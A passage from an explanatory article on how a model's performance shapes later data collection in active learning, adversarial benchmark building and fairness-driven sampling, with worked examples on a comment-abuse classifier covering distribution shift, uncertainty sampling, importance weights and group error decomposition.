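# Model-dependent data in active learning, dynamic benchmarks and fairness-driven sampling

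## How a model can affect the data collected after it

Adaptive data collection means choosing what data to collect next based on how the current machine-learning model performs, such as where it is uncertain or wrong. The data used to train the next model therefore depend on the earlier model. In active learning, the model picks the unlabelled examples that people label next. In adversarial data collection, people write examples that a given model gets wrong. Fairness-driven sampling collects more data from the groups on which the model does worst. *Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity* (Demirel, Kong and colleagues, 2024) treats all three as cases of a model's performance affecting later data collection.

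The underlying procedure is supervised learning. Developers gather examples, each with an input x (say, the text of a comment) and a label y that a person supplied (abusive or not), and split them into a training set and a test set. An algorithm adjusts the model until its errors on the training set are small. The developers then score the model on the test set, which they kept out of training. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls this split the "one simple trick" that the whole field depends on.

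Developers want to know the model's average error over every comment it will ever process, which statisticians call the risk. Nobody can collect all those comments, so developers use the average error on the data they have, as *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains. This substitute works if the training data, the test data and the future comments all come from the same unchanging source. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that the standard theory assumes such a source, one "impervious to any model's predictions". Adaptive data collection deliberately drops that assumption, at least for the data that the team collects.

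### One classifier, three teams

Take a website with a classifier that scores each comment from 0 (surely fine) to 1 (surely abusive). Three teams want to improve it.

The labelling team asks people to label the comments with scores near 0.5. In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) simulated this with comments that already had labels, hiding each label until the model's selection rule picked the comment. The classifier started from 20 labelled comments and received 50 more at a time. The labelled set kept roughly the pool's share of abuse when comments were picked at random, but drifted towards an even balance of abusive and harmless comments when those with scores closest to 0.5 were picked.

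OpenAI used a version of this on live traffic. In an experiment reported in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the current model scored half a million texts in each of three rounds, and the team kept about 2,000 of them for labelling. About 40% of the selected texts contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random. The selection included uncertain texts, high-scoring texts and some random ones, so uncertainty alone does not explain the 40%.

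Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, paid 20 annotators to write posts that a hate-speech classifier would get wrong. They ran four rounds, each time training a new model on the new posts and making it the next target. The annotators' posts fooled the first model 54.7% of the time and the last one 27.7%. The annotators were also getting better at the task, so the drop probably understates how much the model improved. Hateful posts made up 22% of the first model's training data and 54% of the new data. Some of that increase was by design, because from the second round on, half the entries were small rewrites meant to flip the label of an existing post.

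The dialect team gathers posts in the dialect where the classifier errs most. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and compared their output on tweets in African American English and in Standard American English. One classifier flagged 17.8% of the African American English tweets as abusive and 8.0% of the others. The comparison used no abuse labels for the tweets, so some of the gap could come from real differences in content. When the comparison included only tweets that shared a particular keyword, the gap usually narrowed but persisted. Because flagging rates don't measure errors, the dialect team would have to label some posts in each dialect before it knew where the classifier errs most.

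The problem persists. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that one widely used toxicity model scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average, though this too is a gap in scores rather than in errors. By contrast, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) used labelled messages to test how well five open systems told harmful messages from harmless look-alikes in eleven languages. The systems did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

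### The loop in symbols

Write Pₜ for the distribution of the data at round t, meaning how often each combination of comment and label turns up, and fₜ for the model that a team trains on it. The loop is then

Pₜ₊₁ = G(fₜ, Pₜ)

where G stands for whatever the team does between rounds: scoring, choosing, paying writers, labelling. The next data depend on the current model and on the current data.

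The next data distribution depends on the current one as well as the model, mostly because teams keep the data they have. Suppose the labelling team holds 1,000 comments, 100 of them abusive, and adds 500 chosen comments, of which 40% are abusive. The share of abuse rises from 10% to 20%. A second batch of the same size and composition raises it only to 25%, because the dataset is already larger and has a higher share of abuse. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, call this the stateful version of the problem. In the simpler stateless version, the model alone determines the next distribution.

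G rarely depends on everything about the model. Demirel and colleagues assume that the next distribution depends only on a short summary, a statistic Sₜ computed from fₜ and Pₜ. For the dialect team, the summary would be the error rate in each dialect. If two classifiers had the same error rates but different internals, the team would collect the same posts for both. The labelling team needs a score for every comment in its pool, and the writing team needs to know which attempts succeeded. Demirel and colleagues assume that the developer knows which summary matters, and leave discovering it from data to later work.

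Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model, as when an election brings new insults. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates such external changes from internal ones, which follow from decisions or actions that a deployed model prompted. The test is whether the next batch of data would have looked different under a different model. It would have in the case of the three teams, but not, or not much, in the case of the election insults.

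### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution of inputs and labels can be split into factors in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The first version starts with how often each kind of comment occurs, P(x), and then gives the chance that such a comment is abusive, P(y|x). The second starts with how common abuse is, P(y), and then describes what abusive and harmless comments look like, P(x|y). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) links the first version to problems where the input causes the label, and the second to problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. Comments don't fit neatly into either group, because a wish to abuse someone produces the words, but an annotator reading the words produces the label.

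To see the factors move, reduce each comment to one feature, whether it contains profanity. Here are 1,000 invented comments from the site:

| Starting data | Abusive | Not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| No profanity | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A comment with profanity has a 40% chance of being abusive, and one without has a 2.5% chance. Profanity appears in 80% of abusive comments and about 13% of harmless ones.

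**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays fixed. Suppose the site opens a forum for gamers, who swear a great deal:

| Covariate shift | Abusive | Not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| No profanity | 10 | 390 | 400 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The row totals have changed, but the chances within each row are still 40% and 2.5%. The amount of abuse has also risen, from 100 to 250, so a change in class proportions does not by itself prove label shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a similar example of two social media platforms, where a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either platform but the mix of posts differs.

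**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays fixed. An organised campaign might bring in more abuse of the familiar sort:

| Label shift | Abusive | Not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| No profanity | 80 | 520 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Profanity still appears in 80% of abusive comments and about 13% of harmless ones, but the chance that a comment with profanity is abusive has doubled to 80%.

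**Concept shift** is a change in P(y|x), the chance of each label given the input. In the plain case the inputs themselves occur as often as before. The site might rewrite its rules, so that swearing among friends no longer counts as abuse and politely worded contempt does:

| Concept shift | Abusive | Not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| No profanity | 60 | 740 | 800 |
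| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Every total matches the starting table, so someone who monitored only the amount of swearing and the amount of abuse would see no change. Labels can also change without the site changing its rules. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators were significantly less likely to call the same tweet offensive after learning its likely dialect.

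How much a shift lowers a classifier's accuracy depends on the kind of shift. A hypothetical classifier that flags every comment with profanity and nothing else correctly classifies 86% of the starting comments. With no change to the classifier, its accuracy is 63% after the covariate shift, 84% after the label shift and 78% after the concept shift.

A team needs labels to tell the kinds of shift apart. Suppose it has only unlabelled new comments and sees that 400 in 1,000 now contain profanity, up from 200. The label shift above would produce that number, with 400 abusive comments, but so would a covariate shift, with 175 abusive comments (40% of 400 plus 2.5% of 600). *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) shows this more generally: under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate the two. The distinction matters because the corrections differ. For covariate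 shift, Dive into Deep Learning describes weighting each training example by the ratio of how often its input occurs in the new data to how often it occurred in the old. The correction for label shift uses the same ratio for the example's label. Concept shift has no comparable correction, and in extreme cases the textbook recommends collecting new labels and starting again.

Real changes may also combine several kinds of shift. For example, the gamers and the abuse campaign could arrive in the same month. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies the broader family of changes that any sequence of covariate and label shifts produces. A later section covers which kinds the three teams cause.

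### The sample, the test set and the population

A model can cause a shift in any of three bodies of data: the sample it trains on, the test set used to evaluate it, and the population it serves. Two scores are comparable only if the test set stayed the same or someone knows how it changed. A retrained model can fit its new sample well and still do badly on the site, because the sample no longer has the site's mix of comments.

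When a labelling team chooses which comments to label, it changes the training sample but not the comments that people post. Kirk and colleagues also kept the test set fixed in their simulation, so their scores from different rounds can be compared. Markov and colleagues likewise compared their models on one validation set of about 5,500 texts from production traffic. They also kept selecting some texts at random, so that part of the training data would still resemble what users send.

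The writing team can also change the test set. Vidgen and colleagues set aside a tenth of each round's posts for testing, which gave them four test sets of increasing difficulty. Their final model scored 92 out of 100 on the posts from the first round and 76 on those from the fourth. Someone who saw only the two scores could easily think they came from different models, one worse than the other.

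The population changes when the people on the site respond to the classifier. If the site hides comments that score above some threshold, some users will start to misspell their insults. Vidgen and colleagues note that people often try to get around such models in the real world, and Dive into Deep Learning gives the similar example of spammers, who learn to write messages unlike any the filter has processed. A team that samples from the site will collect data affected by this change, even though no team chose it.

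A model can also affect the sample differently from the population, a problem Rodemann and colleagues study. In their example, a company tests a new routing app on selected users in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. The test users avoid roads where the app predicts congestion, which changes the data on them, while drivers who haven't seen the predictions drive as before. After the release, everyone can react to the predictions. Rodemann and colleagues ask how much the company can conclude about all drivers from a sample that its own model has already altered. The formal framework for such questions is performative prediction. A later section explains it and covers cases in which a prediction changes the outcome it was meant to forecast.

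## Active learning: models that choose their own training data

Active learning goes back at least to the late 1980s. Teams use it when they have more examples than they can label. Its effect on the data is easier to trace than that of dynamic benchmarks or fairness-driven sampling, because only the training sample changes. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* (Rodemann and Bailie, 2025) likewise distinguishes methods that adapt the sample from predictions that alter the population.

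### From invented queries to uncertainty sampling

In one of the first versions of active learning, which Angluin described in 1988, the learning algorithm generated its own inputs and asked for their labels. Baum and Lang tried this with handwritten characters in 1992, but many of the generated images contained no recognisable symbol, so nobody could label them (Settles, *Active Learning Literature Survey*, 2009). Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed a method that instead takes real unlabelled examples one at a time and decides whether to ask for each one's label.

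Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a method that chooses which examples a person should label. It keeps every classifier, within a chosen family, that fits all the labels so far. If these classifiers all agree about a new example, the method infers the label without a person's help. If any two disagree, a person labels the example, and the method discards the classifiers that got it wrong.

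This can save many labels. Suppose each comment has a single number, such as its share of insulting words, and that every comment above some unknown cut-off is abusive and every comment below it is harmless. To place the cut-off with an error rate of at most ε, a team needs roughly 1/ε random labels. But it could also sort 1/ε unlabelled comments by their number and ask for the label of the middle one, which rules out half the possible cut-offs, then repeat this with the comments that remain. That takes about log₂(1/ε) labels, so for an error rate of one in a million, the team needs about 20 labels instead of a million. However, this method assumes that some cut-off makes no mistakes, which is rarely true of real comments. Keeping track of every surviving classifier is also impractical for most families of classifiers.

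Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, kept a single classifier and relied on its own probability estimates. They called the method uncertainty sampling:

1. Train a first classifier on a few labelled examples.
2. Score every example in the unlabelled pool.
3. Pick the few examples about which the classifier is least certain.
4. Have a person label them.
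5. Retrain on everything labelled so far and return to step 2, until the person stops or the money runs out.

Lewis and Gale tested the method on 319,463 headlines from the Associated Press newswire, using ten rare categories such as stories about bonds. The rarest category covered 0.07% of the headlines and the most common about 0.5%. Random samples are nearly useless at such rates. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a category, a team that labels 500 at random has a 61% chance of finding none. Each run began with three headlines from the category and then added four at a time, two to which the classifier gave probabilities just above 0.5 and two just below, until it had 999 labels.

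In most cases random sampling needed 100,000 labels or more to match what uncertainty sampling achieved with fewer than 1,000, and in some cases the ratio reached 500 to 1. However, in six of the ten categories, the classifier trained on 999 chosen headlines did better than one trained on all 319,463. Extra data should not hurt that much, and Lewis and Gale suspected that their training procedure handled large samples badly, probably because it allowed several thousand features. So part of the 500-fold saving reflects a weak baseline. Results also varied between runs. When the three starting headlines represented the category poorly, uncertainty sampling took many rounds to find more examples of it.

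With two classes, the least certain example is the one whose probability is nearest 0.5. With three or more classes there are several ways to measure uncertainty. Write P(y|x) for the model's probability of label y, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ for the most probable and second most probable labels. Settles describes least confidence and entropy, and margin sampling is another common choice:

- Least confidence picks the x with the largest 1 − P(ŷ₁|x).
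- Margin sampling picks the x with the smallest P(ŷ₁|x) − P(ŷ₂|x).
- Entropy sampling picks the x with the largest −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x), summed over all labels.

Here are three invented comments that a classifier could label abusive, spam or harmless:

| Comment | Abusive | Spam | Harmless | 1 − top probability | Gap between top two | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | **0.01** | 0.74 |
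| B | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.12 | **0.54** | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.22 | **1.05** |

Margin sampling picks comment A because two labels are almost tied. It doesn't account for the classifier having nearly ruled out the third. Entropy sampling picks comment C because all three labels remain possible.

Settles illustrates the benefit with 400 invented points in two groups. A classifier trained on 30 random labels was right 70% of the time, and one trained on 30 chosen by uncertainty was right 90% of the time. The groups lie so far apart that the best possible boundary would be right about 98% of the time, so the random sample was probably unlucky. His test on real messages about baseball and hockey is more typical. Averaged over ten runs, 30 labels gave an accuracy of 81% with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random sampling.

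### How the chosen sample misleads

Uncertainty sampling has a flaw that more labels cannot fix. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, show it with data on a line. In terms of the comment site, suppose 1,000 comments fall into four groups from left to right, and the classifier must choose one cut-off, calling everything to the right of it abusive:

| Group | Comments | True label | Errors with cut-off w | Errors with cut-off w* |
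|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | Harmless | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | Abusive | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | Left half harmless, right half abusive | 0 | 25 |
| 4 | 450 | Abusive | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 50 (5%) | 25 (2.5%) |

The best cut-off, w*, lies between groups 1 and 2. The other, w, lies in the middle of group 3 and makes twice as many errors.

The team starts with a few random labels. Because 90% of the comments are in the outer groups, 20 starting labels have about a 12% chance of all coming from there. In that case, the first cut-off lands in group 3, near the centre of the line. The comments closest to it are also in group 3, so the team keeps labelling comments from that group and moving the cut-off slightly. The cut-off settles at w, and the team never labels a comment from group 2, because the classifier scores all of them as safely harmless. Random sampling would have found group 2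 quickly, since about one label in twenty would have come from it.

Uncertainty sampling isn't statistically consistent, meaning that it can fail to reach the best available classifier even with unlimited labels. Dasgupta and Hsu expect this problem to be worse in data with many features, where a group is easier to overlook.

One fix is to return to keeping many classifiers. If the starting labels come only from the outer groups, every cut-off between those groups is still possible, and some of them disagree about group 2. A method that requests labels wherever plausible classifiers disagree will therefore request some from group 2. Dasgupta describes a version that also works when no classifier is perfect, because it discards a classifier only when its error is clearly worse than the best one's. Dasgupta and Hsu's own fix sorts the pool into nested clusters before any labelling, then draws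 comments at random within clusters, taking more from those with mixed labels.

### Weighting the labels

Another repair keeps the uneven selection but corrects for it afterwards. In the scheme that Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proposed, comments arrive one at a time. For each comment xₜ the algorithm sets a probability pₜ, higher where a label looks more useful, and flips a coin that comes up heads with that probability. On heads, a person supplies the label and the comment enters the training set with weight 1/pₜ. On tails, the algorithm moves on. After T comments, the estimated loss of a classifier h is

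L_T(h) = (1/T) Σ (Qₜ/pₜ) · loss(h(xₜ), yₜ)

where Qₜ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The average of Qₜ/pₜ is pₜ × (1/pₜ) + (1 − pₜ) × 0 = 1, so each comment counts once on average, however likely or unlikely its selection was. The estimate is therefore unbiased for every h.

Suppose the site applies this to the four groups. The current cut-off is w, so the algorithm always asks about group 3 and asks about everything else with probability 0.1. These are the labels the team can expect:

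| Group | Comments | Chance of a label | Expected labels | Labelled errors of w | Labelled errors of w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 0.1 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 4 | 450 | 0.1 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 145 | 5 | 25 |

Without weights, the error rate appears to be 3.4% for w (5 of 145 comments) and 17.2% for w* (25 of 145), so a team relying on these estimates would keep w, the worse cut-off. With weights, each of w's five errors counts ten times because they are in group 2, while each of w*'s 25 errors, in group 3, counts once. The estimates become 50 in 1,000 (5%) for w and 25 in 1,000 (2.5%) for w*, which are the true error rates.

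*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that this correction can be exact because the algorithm sets the selection probabilities itself, and nobody has to estimate how skewed the sample is.

Weighting the labels makes the error estimates noisier. The number of labels from group 2 will vary around five from run to run, and since each one counts for ten comments, the estimated error of w typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. If the algorithm asked about group 2 with probability 0.01, each label would count for 100 comments, and there would be a 60% chance of getting no label from the group. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that the method is consistent provided pₜ never falls below some fixed minimum, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the minimum shrinks. With a minimum of 0.1, it allows for up to 200 times as many labels as ordinary supervised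 learning needs. They therefore recommend choosing pₜ based on how much the remaining plausible classifiers differ in their loss on the comment, and proved that this never does much worse than labelling everything.

They also found a limit on the savings. If the best available classifier still has an error rate of η, then on some data every active method needs roughly η times as many labels as random sampling. When η is 10%, the saving on such data is tenfold at best, compared with the drop from a million labels to 20 in the error-free case.

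The measured savings were smaller still. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, the algorithm matched a classifier that used all 2,000 labels while using less than a third of them. A simpler version, run on five standard datasets, used between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error rate was within one percentage point of that of full labelling on four datasets and about three points lower on the fifth, which had only 230 test examples. Theorists still use the scheme. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) takes it as an example when deriving bounds on the error of models trained on data that arrive in sequence.

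### Why the correction can fail to help neural networks

Most applications have a fixed pool, and the 1/p weights don't carry over to it directly. Once someone has labelled a comment it leaves the pool, and this changes the chances for all the comments that remain. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out weights that allow for this. Suppose a team labels M comments out of a pool of N, and let qₘ be the probability with which the m-th comment was the one selected at that step. Their estimate of the risk is

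R = (1/M) Σ vₘ · lossₘ, with vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1)

At step m, N − m + 1 comments are left, so under random selection qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is exactly 1. Suppose the pool has 1,000 comments and 100 of them will be labeled. If the first comment selected was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random selection, its weight is about 0.19. If it was a tenth as likely, its weight is about 9.1. As the number of labels approaches the size of the pool, all the weights approach 1, because there is less selection to correct for.

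The correction requires every remaining comment to have some chance of selection. Lewis and Gale's rule doesn't meet this condition, because it always takes the comments nearest 0.5. All others have zero probability of selection, and no weight can make up for their absence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest adding randomness to such rules, for instance by picking comments at random some fixed share of the time.

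Their weights removed the bias in every test where the model was already fixed and only its error was being estimated. When used during training, the weights improved linear regression, which fits a straight line and cannot curve to fit a few unusual points. But they had little effect on a neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained to recognise digits and items of clothing, or made it slightly worse.

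Farquhar and colleagues attribute these results to two opposing errors in the training loss. Overfitting makes the loss too low, because a flexible model fits its training examples more closely than it will fit new ones. Active selection makes it too high, because the chosen examples are harder than average. With the digits, the two errors were similar in size and partly cancelled, so correcting for active selection exposed the overfitting. With the clothing images, overfitting was by far the larger error, so the correction hardly mattered. In linear regression, there was little overfitting to offset the error from active selection.

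This is good evidence that unweighted selection can work with neural networks, but it comes from small image tasks. It does not show that the bias is safe to ignore, because the cancellation depends on two unrelated quantities happening to match. Farquhar and colleagues still recommend the weights where overfitting is mild or where the classes are very unequal in size, and they see almost no reason to omit them when estimating a finished model's error. Of the 15 widely cited papers on active learning with neural networks that they checked, two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

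### When another model inherits the data

Datasets often stay in use after the models that selected them have been replaced. In the four-group example, suppose the site later replaces its single cut-off with a decision tree, which can divide the line in several places. A tree with three divisions could classify all 1,000 comments correctly. But if uncertainty sampling chose the training set, it may contain no comments from group 2, so the tree would be trained without any evidence that the group exists. A random sample of 100 labelled comments would have included about five from that group.

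Earlier findings on real data were mixed. Lewis and Catlett (1994) found that decision trees benefited from examples chosen by a different kind of classifier, while Baldridge and Osborne (2004) found that data selected by one parser worked poorly for training others. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) trained successor models on actively chosen data and found that they did not consistently beat models trained on random samples. Even when the model stayed the same, the benefits of active learning did not carry over reliably from one task to another.

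The second finding matters because a team with a labelling budget has to pick one selection rule in advance, while a researcher can try five and report the best. If random sampling would have been better, the team learns this only after spending the money. Importance weights help only in part. They keep the estimate of any successor model's error unbiased, but that estimate may be very noisy if the old model rarely selected the comments that the new one gets wrong.

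### What simulated studies leave out

Nearly all of these results come from simulations on data that already had labels, such as Lewis and Gale's headlines and the abusive comments that Kirk and colleagues used. In *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, Margatina and Aletras (2023) list how such studies differ from real use.

- **Starting data.** Researchers often choose the first labelled examples so that the classes are balanced or match the proportions in the pool. A real team cannot, because it doesn't yet know the labels.
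- **Tuning.** Comparing five selection rules over ten rounds, with five random starts and five datasets, already means training 1,250 models. Researchers seldom have the computing power to tune each one as well. A real team trains one series of models and can tune it, and a different rule might then come out ahead.
- **Failed training.** Large models sometimes fail to train on small samples. Their uncertainty scores then mean nothing, and the selection is in effect random.
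- **Labelling effort.** Simulations count every label as equally expensive, although examples that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too.

Longer labelling times can cancel the saving from using fewer labels. In the least favourable of Beygelzimer and colleagues' five datasets, the algorithm used 82% of the labels. If the chosen examples had taken 22% longer to label than average, it would have saved no labelling time.

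Margatina and Aletras suggest that simulations may give a lower bound on how well active learning works with real data. The problems they list with simulations make this hard to accept in general. Using untuned models may well understate the benefit, but starting with balanced data and assuming that all labels cost the same overstate it.

Practitioners seem to share the doubts. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of people who work on language processing, found that many still don't use active learning because they doubt its benefits and because the labelling tools take effort to set up. It also reports that those who do use it mostly stop when time or money runs out, rather than when a measure shows that more labels would add little.

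### Language models and problems solved only sometimes

The same survey reports that large language models have become the usual model for active learning. They need fewer labels, so active learning can save fewer of them, and the results are mixed. Margatina and Aletras cite a 2020 study by Ein-Dor and colleagues in which active learning beat random sampling where the classes were most unequal in size, the same condition that favoured Lewis and Gale's method. They also cite a 2021 study by Karamcheti and colleagues in which eight active learning methods all failed to beat random sampling for training models to answer questions about images. The methods kept selecting clusters of unusual examples that the models could not learn.

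Snijders and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When they removed the hard-to-learn examples from the pool, uncertainty sampling matched and even outperformed random sampling. So a high uncertainty score can mean either that a label would be informative or that the model can't learn from the example, and a team can't tell which from the score alone.

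Developers also select training problems in reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a proof. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. No one has to label anything, but every attempt takes computing time, so the developer keeps only problems that the current model solves on some attempts but not others.

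The reason lies in the variance of the reward. Let p be the chance that the model solves a given problem. The reward R is always 0 or 1, so R² equals R, and both have the average p. The variance is therefore

Var(R) = E[R²] − (E[R])² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

This is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds, 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. For two outcomes, uncertainty sampling would also choose the problems with p closest to 0.5 if it knew p.

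Variance matters because many training methods compare each solution's reward with the average reward for the same problem. If the model makes eight attempts and two succeed, the average reward is 0.25. The correct solutions score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training shifts the model towards the correct ones. The variance is the average squared difference, 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

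A toy model shows how the rate of improvement can depend on the current success rate. Suppose the chance of success follows the logistic curve p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a single number. Its slope is p(1 − p), so raising θ by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to the success rate when p is 0.5, but only about 0.9 points when p is 0.1.

The developer doesn't know p, however, and has to estimate it from a few attempts. A problem looks useless if the attempts all succeed or all fail, and with eight attempts the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is less than 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.1 and 92% when p is 0.01. The filter thus throws out many of the hardest problems that the model can occasionally solve. It also keeps some problems from which the model learns little. On a yes-or-no question, pure guessing gives a success rate of 0.5 and the greatest possible variance, though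 the lucky solutions contain no better reasoning than the unlucky ones.

Dasgupta and Hsu's trap can reappear here. If a developer removes every problem that the first model fails, a later model that could solve a third of them will never attempt one. Weighting cannot make up for the missing problems, because their chance of selection is zero. The developer has to keep testing a few of them as the model improves, even though most of those attempts will fail.

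## Collecting data for the groups a model serves worst

A high error rate in a group, like a high uncertainty score on a single example, can have more than one cause. The group may have too little training data, or its labels may depend on something that nobody recorded. Collecting more examples helps only in the first case. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, showed how to split the difference in error between two groups by cause.

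### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues consider training the same type of classifier many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size. They call the prediction that most of these classifiers make about a person the main prediction. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible predictions. For example, if two people have identical records but only one earns more than $50,000, no classifier can be right about both. Bias is the error from the main prediction differing from the best possible one, for instance because the classifier can only draw straight boundaries and the true boundary is curved. Variance is the error from individual classifiers that differ from the main prediction because of the particular sample they were trained on.

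For a group a, the three add up to the expected error:

error(a) = N(a) + B(a) + V(a)

The gap between groups 0 and 1 is therefore

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

More data of the same kind reduces only the variance, V. Large samples resemble one another more than small ones do, so classifiers trained on them agree more often. But more data doesn't let a classifier limited to straight boundaries fit a curved one, or distinguish two people with identical records. Extra data can even increase the error when there are only two classes and the main prediction about someone is wrong. Any classifier that departs from that prediction is then right, so V counts as negative.

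Chen and colleagues tested this on census records of 32,561 people, using a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to predict who earned more than $50,000. The classifier missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut the gap between the two miss rates by 40%. To estimate what still more data would do, they fitted curves of the form

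error = αn^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of examples and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The curves implied that the gap in miss rates would shrink to about 4 percentage points. The gap in false alarms, where the classifier wrongly predicted a high income, was already about 8 points, and the curves implied that it would stay there.

The floor δ is hard to estimate. One method put the noise in the census data at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, while another put it at 4% or less for both. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that noise and bias are both defined relative to the best possible classifier, which researchers rarely have.

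Recording more about each person can reduce error that sampling more people would not. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, the error for patients with cancer ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and more training data seemed unlikely to help. They recommended adding information such as laboratory results. The accuracy of the records matters too. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that measurement errors flatten a fitted line, which most hurts groups whose average is far from the population's.

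Adding examples from only one group also changes each group's bias, because a model shared by two groups is a compromise between them that depends on the mix of examples. This probably explains part of another result from Chen and colleagues, who predicted the star ratings of book reviews from their text. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women, and the squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for books by men. They then fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from about 190 to 1,939. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. However, the full dataset had about as many reviews of women's books to train on, so the second test differed mainly in having far fewer reviews of men's books. It also used a simpler type of model, so it is unclear how much the mix alone contributed.

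### Drawing from the worst-off group

Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, turned targeted collection into an algorithm. Its goal is the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible. Many other fairness methods try to equalise error rates, which a developer can also achieve by making predictions worse for the better-served group. The algorithm works as follows:

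1. Start with any model, and set aside a comparison set with labelled examples from every group.
2. Measure the model's loss for each group on the comparison set.
3. Draw a new labelled example from the group with the highest loss.
4. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its loss on that example.
5. Return to step 2. After T rounds, average the parameters of all the models along the way.

The guarantee covers convex losses, which have no misleading local low points. Logistic regression qualifies, but neural networks generally don't. On average over the random draws,

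highest group loss ≤ lowest achievable value + WL/√T + 2R

W is the greatest distance the parameters can move from their starting values, L bounds how steeply the loss can change, and R bounds the error in estimating any group's loss from the comparison set. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the second term. The third depends mostly on the group with the fewest comparison examples, so a team needs a fair number of labels from a small group before it can reliably tell how badly the model serves that group.

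The proof bounds the average loss during training from below and above. Every example comes from the group that is worst off at that moment, so this average is at least about as high as the final model's loss on its own worst group. The small adjustments guarantee that the average is not much higher than the best fixed model's loss on the same examples. Those examples are a mixture of groups, so the best fixed model's loss on them is at most its loss on its own worst group.

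Abernethy and colleagues tested the method on 101,766 hospital records, predicting which patients would return. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the error for the two oldest age groups on patients not used in training. On two datasets with fewer than 2,000 records each, the worst group's loss fell, but other groups' losses usually rose. A small neural network also improved for its worst group, though without a guarantee. All of these tests used data that was already labelled, so they leave out the work of finding people and labelling their data.

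### When the hardest group takes every label

In the example of the website's dialect team, suppose that users write in two dialects, A and B, in equal numbers. Even with unlimited data, the classifier would misclassify 5% of comments in A and 20% in B, perhaps because more of the B comments depend on context that the site doesn't store. For simplicity, assume that each dialect's error rate equals this floor plus 100/√n percentage points, where n counts only the labels in that dialect. With 25 labels each to start, the error rates are 25% for A and 40% for B.

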